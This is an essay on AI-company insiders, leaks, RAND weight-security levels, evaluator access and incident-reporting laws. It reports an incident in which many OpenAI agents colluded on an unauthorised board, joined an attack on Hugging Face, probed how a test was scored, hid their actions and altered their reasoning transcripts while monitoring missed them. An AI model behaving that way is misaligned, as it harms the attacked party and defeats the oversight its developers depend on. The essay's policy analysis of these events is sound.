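Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, the nonprofit where Greenblatt was chief scientist. In *Ten people on the inside*, he plans for a company that is careless and in a hurry. It pays lip service to the risks of AI, but only ten of its employees are seriously worried about misalignment. He thinks having ten such employees is much better than having none.

The ten would collect concrete evidence of danger, do alignment research and add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape. They would have little influence, so their safeguards would have to use few resources and barely inconvenience anyone else. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. Their position would be secure only as long as the company found it easier to let them carry on than to fire them.

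Sabotage by any of the ten would ruin this arrangement by giving the company an excellent reason to fire the other nine. The insiders are useful here because of the same restraint that worries the alarmed reader. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. But Soares thinks that staff whose jobs require silence should leave and say why.

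Readers of *Ten people on the inside* doubted that the ten could achieve so much. One thought that almost every useful safeguard disrupts other people's work, and that the ten might realistically get 0.3% of the computing power, though they could still do useful work with that. Another pointed out that the company could separate its teams so that the ten never saw the riskiest work, or decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them. It could also use automation to run a secret project with a small trusted group. That would be Kokotajlo's scenario, and the ten may not know about the project.

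Leaks have little bearing on this plan, since the ten could carry it out without any. OpenAI's mixed treatment of its safety staff is more relevant. The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power is a bad sign, and the dismissals of October 2026 show how abruptly safety researchers can lose their jobs, whatever the reason. But Saunders and his colleagues won OpenAI's promise about high-risk models by arguing for it inside the company.

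One reader asked Shlegeris about whistleblowing and anonymous leaking, which might work well with concrete evidence of risk. The ten insiders would have the best evidence, but they would also be the first suspects. They could probably leak only once before the company stopped tolerating them, so they would want to save that leak for something serious.

### The security levels

People now discuss security at AI companies using levels from RAND's 2024 study. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, and comes with suggested measures. The table lists the attackers and some of the measures that apply to staff.

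| Level | Meant to stop | Measures that concern staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Regular training, and drills to find people who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access to the weights, and an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
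| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND deliberately left insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level meant to stop a disgruntled employee. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. The experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger and that companies should make a serious effort to reduce it, but only two of the 32 people it interviewed specialised in insider threats.

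A company that aims for SL2 therefore isn't claiming that it can stop its own staff. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends roughly SL2 security for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 only for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

In its ASL-3 standard, which it first applied to a model in May 2025, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights but explicitly excluded attempts by "sophisticated insiders". It defined these as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. They are roughly the employees best placed to steal a model, and some may also have been able to damage one.

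People argued online about whom the definition covered. A critic pointed out that, read literally, it could include managers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. An Anthropic employee replied that he had taken it to mean people with authorised access to the weights, most of them at Anthropic. He had asked around but couldn't find out why the policy used broader words. The critic answered that on this narrower reading Anthropic was promising to stop many of the cloud companies' staff, and he doubted that it could. Another participant thought Amazon's hardware already prevented Amazon staff from reading customers' data.

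Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy in February 2026, so the 2025 definition is a poor guide to its controls today, but it does bear on the earlier record. For at least some of that time, Anthropic did not claim that it could stop these insiders from stealing the weights, yet none of them is known to have done so. This is only modest evidence for the comforting reading, because Anthropic may have had controls it didn't promise, and because theft would not have served a frightened employee's purpose.

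### What narrower access costs

Giving fewer people access makes theft and sabotage less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a danger and report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person on a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging it and a 1 in 20 chance of noticing and reporting a serious danger. With 100 people, the chance of at least one act of sabotage is about 10%, and the chance of at least one report is over 99%. With ten people, those chances fall to about 1% and 40%.

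This formula also underlies the unilateralist's curse. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who acts on a false alarm, but also more likely to contain someone who speaks up about a real danger.

The trade-off is less severe if a company grants permission to observe a model separately from permission to copy or alter it. RAND suggests that most people who work with a model should reach it only through restricted software that makes copying difficult, which would ease the conflict between security and productivity. An evaluator could then study the model's behaviour without being able to take or change it. The company could also let many people see the results of safety tests while allowing very few to alter the weights.

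It works much less well for know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that make models better, and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen is enough to reveal some of them. To protect these techniques, a company has to control who talks to whom. But staff also share warnings through such conversations, and Korbak and Balesni both say they lost their jobs over contacts with outside safety researchers that they thought the company allowed.

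Strict separation also slows safety research. People who design monitoring for the newest models need to experiment on them and compare results with other teams. If every experiment requires approval and colleagues can't discuss their findings, the company may get worse at noticing that its model misbehaves, even as it gets better at preventing theft.

Secrecy may not even work against the foreign governments it is aimed at. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says that security experts at major AI companies have told him "of course we're probably penetrated" by the Chinese government, and that stronger measures would slow the companies down in the race. His account is second-hand, and several of the companies have since tightened their security. But if the experts were right, restricting what staff know could hide a project from voters and legislators without hiding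 it from a foreign state. Kokotajlo's favourite example is the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than the US Congress did.

### What METR was shown

Outside evaluators are the most obvious substitute for leaks, because a company can let them see its work without an employee having to break a promise. An early test was the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to examine how its agents had behaved.

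METR saw enough to publish an account on 26 August that gave the public more detail about how an AI company's systems behaved than any leak has. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Their instructions had not told them to succeed by any means.

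But METR's investigation was brief and did not cover everything. People who discussed the report online said that METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI did not show it a lot of relevant material. Some of them wanted Congress to subpoena the rest. The public still lacks a full account of what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack. One commentator was more worried that a more capable internal model had hacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and complained that METR had not had the chance to focus on several other troubling aspects of the affair.

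Complete access would not have removed all doubt either. Investigators can't read tens of thousands of messages unaided, so they used AI tools to review the agents' records. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who called those tools "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning.

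Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Gioino reports that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test, that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, and that the agents had been passing notes to each other for months.

The strongest example supporting the alarming reading is the warning about weak monitoring that two OpenAI employees emailed to executives months before the attack. The employees recognised the problem and used the proper channel, but outsiders heard about the warning two months too late. An earlier leak might not have prevented the attack, since a newspaper story about weak monitoring might not have persuaded OpenAI to turn the safeguards on.

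### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators already working inside a company might prevent an accident that investigators could only explain afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let some in. These evaluators have advantages over leakers because they can check whether an alarming claim is true, understand the tests, and can report what they find without risking their careers. Some also know the companies from having worked there, such as Benton, who left Anthropic for METR.

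Outside evaluators can't fully replace leaks, though, because a leaker can reveal something that evaluators didn't know to ask about. The company also chooses its evaluators, and those who want their agreements renewed have a reason to be tactful. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research limit substantive conversations to employees the company has approved, which makes it hard for Apollo to hear from a worried engineer without that approval.

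A simple test of such an arrangement is whether the two employees who sent the emails about monitoring could have taken their concern to the evaluators without going through OpenAI first. Apollo's terms did not allow this unless OpenAI had already approved those employees. Letting any employee speak to the evaluators in confidence would pose little security risk to the company if the evaluators were bound to protect its technical secrets.

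### Incident reports and protected channels

Laws can require companies to report incidents even if nobody leaks them. California's 15-day rule covers some incidents in which nobody is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The agents' attempts to cover their tracks in July could plausibly qualify. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

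But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had gone public. Companies are also the first to judge whether an incident meets the legal definition. California keeps the reports confidential, so they inform officials but don't warn the public the way a leak does.

Another part of SB 53 is more relevant to secret development. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company that was hiding a powerful system would have to describe the danger, avoid assessing it, or mislead the state. The summary is far less than Kokotajlo asked for, because the company writes it and the public doesn't see it. But it would give at least a few officials a reason to ask questions before a model's release.

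Such duties also make insiders more useful. An employee who sees that a summary leaves out the company's most capable model can report a specific violation to the attorney general. A specific violation is easier to prove and safer to report than a general fear about where the technology is heading. The whistleblower laws can then protect her as they protect people who report ordinary lawbreaking.

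Even with a protected channel for reporting concerns, an employee can't report a model she doesn't know exists. Forethought recommends that a significant number of employees be told about a company's capabilities and how it uses them, even when the information is too sensitive to publish. If a company told only the forty people on a project, all chosen by its leaders, the thousands of other employees who might have used the channel would have nothing to report.
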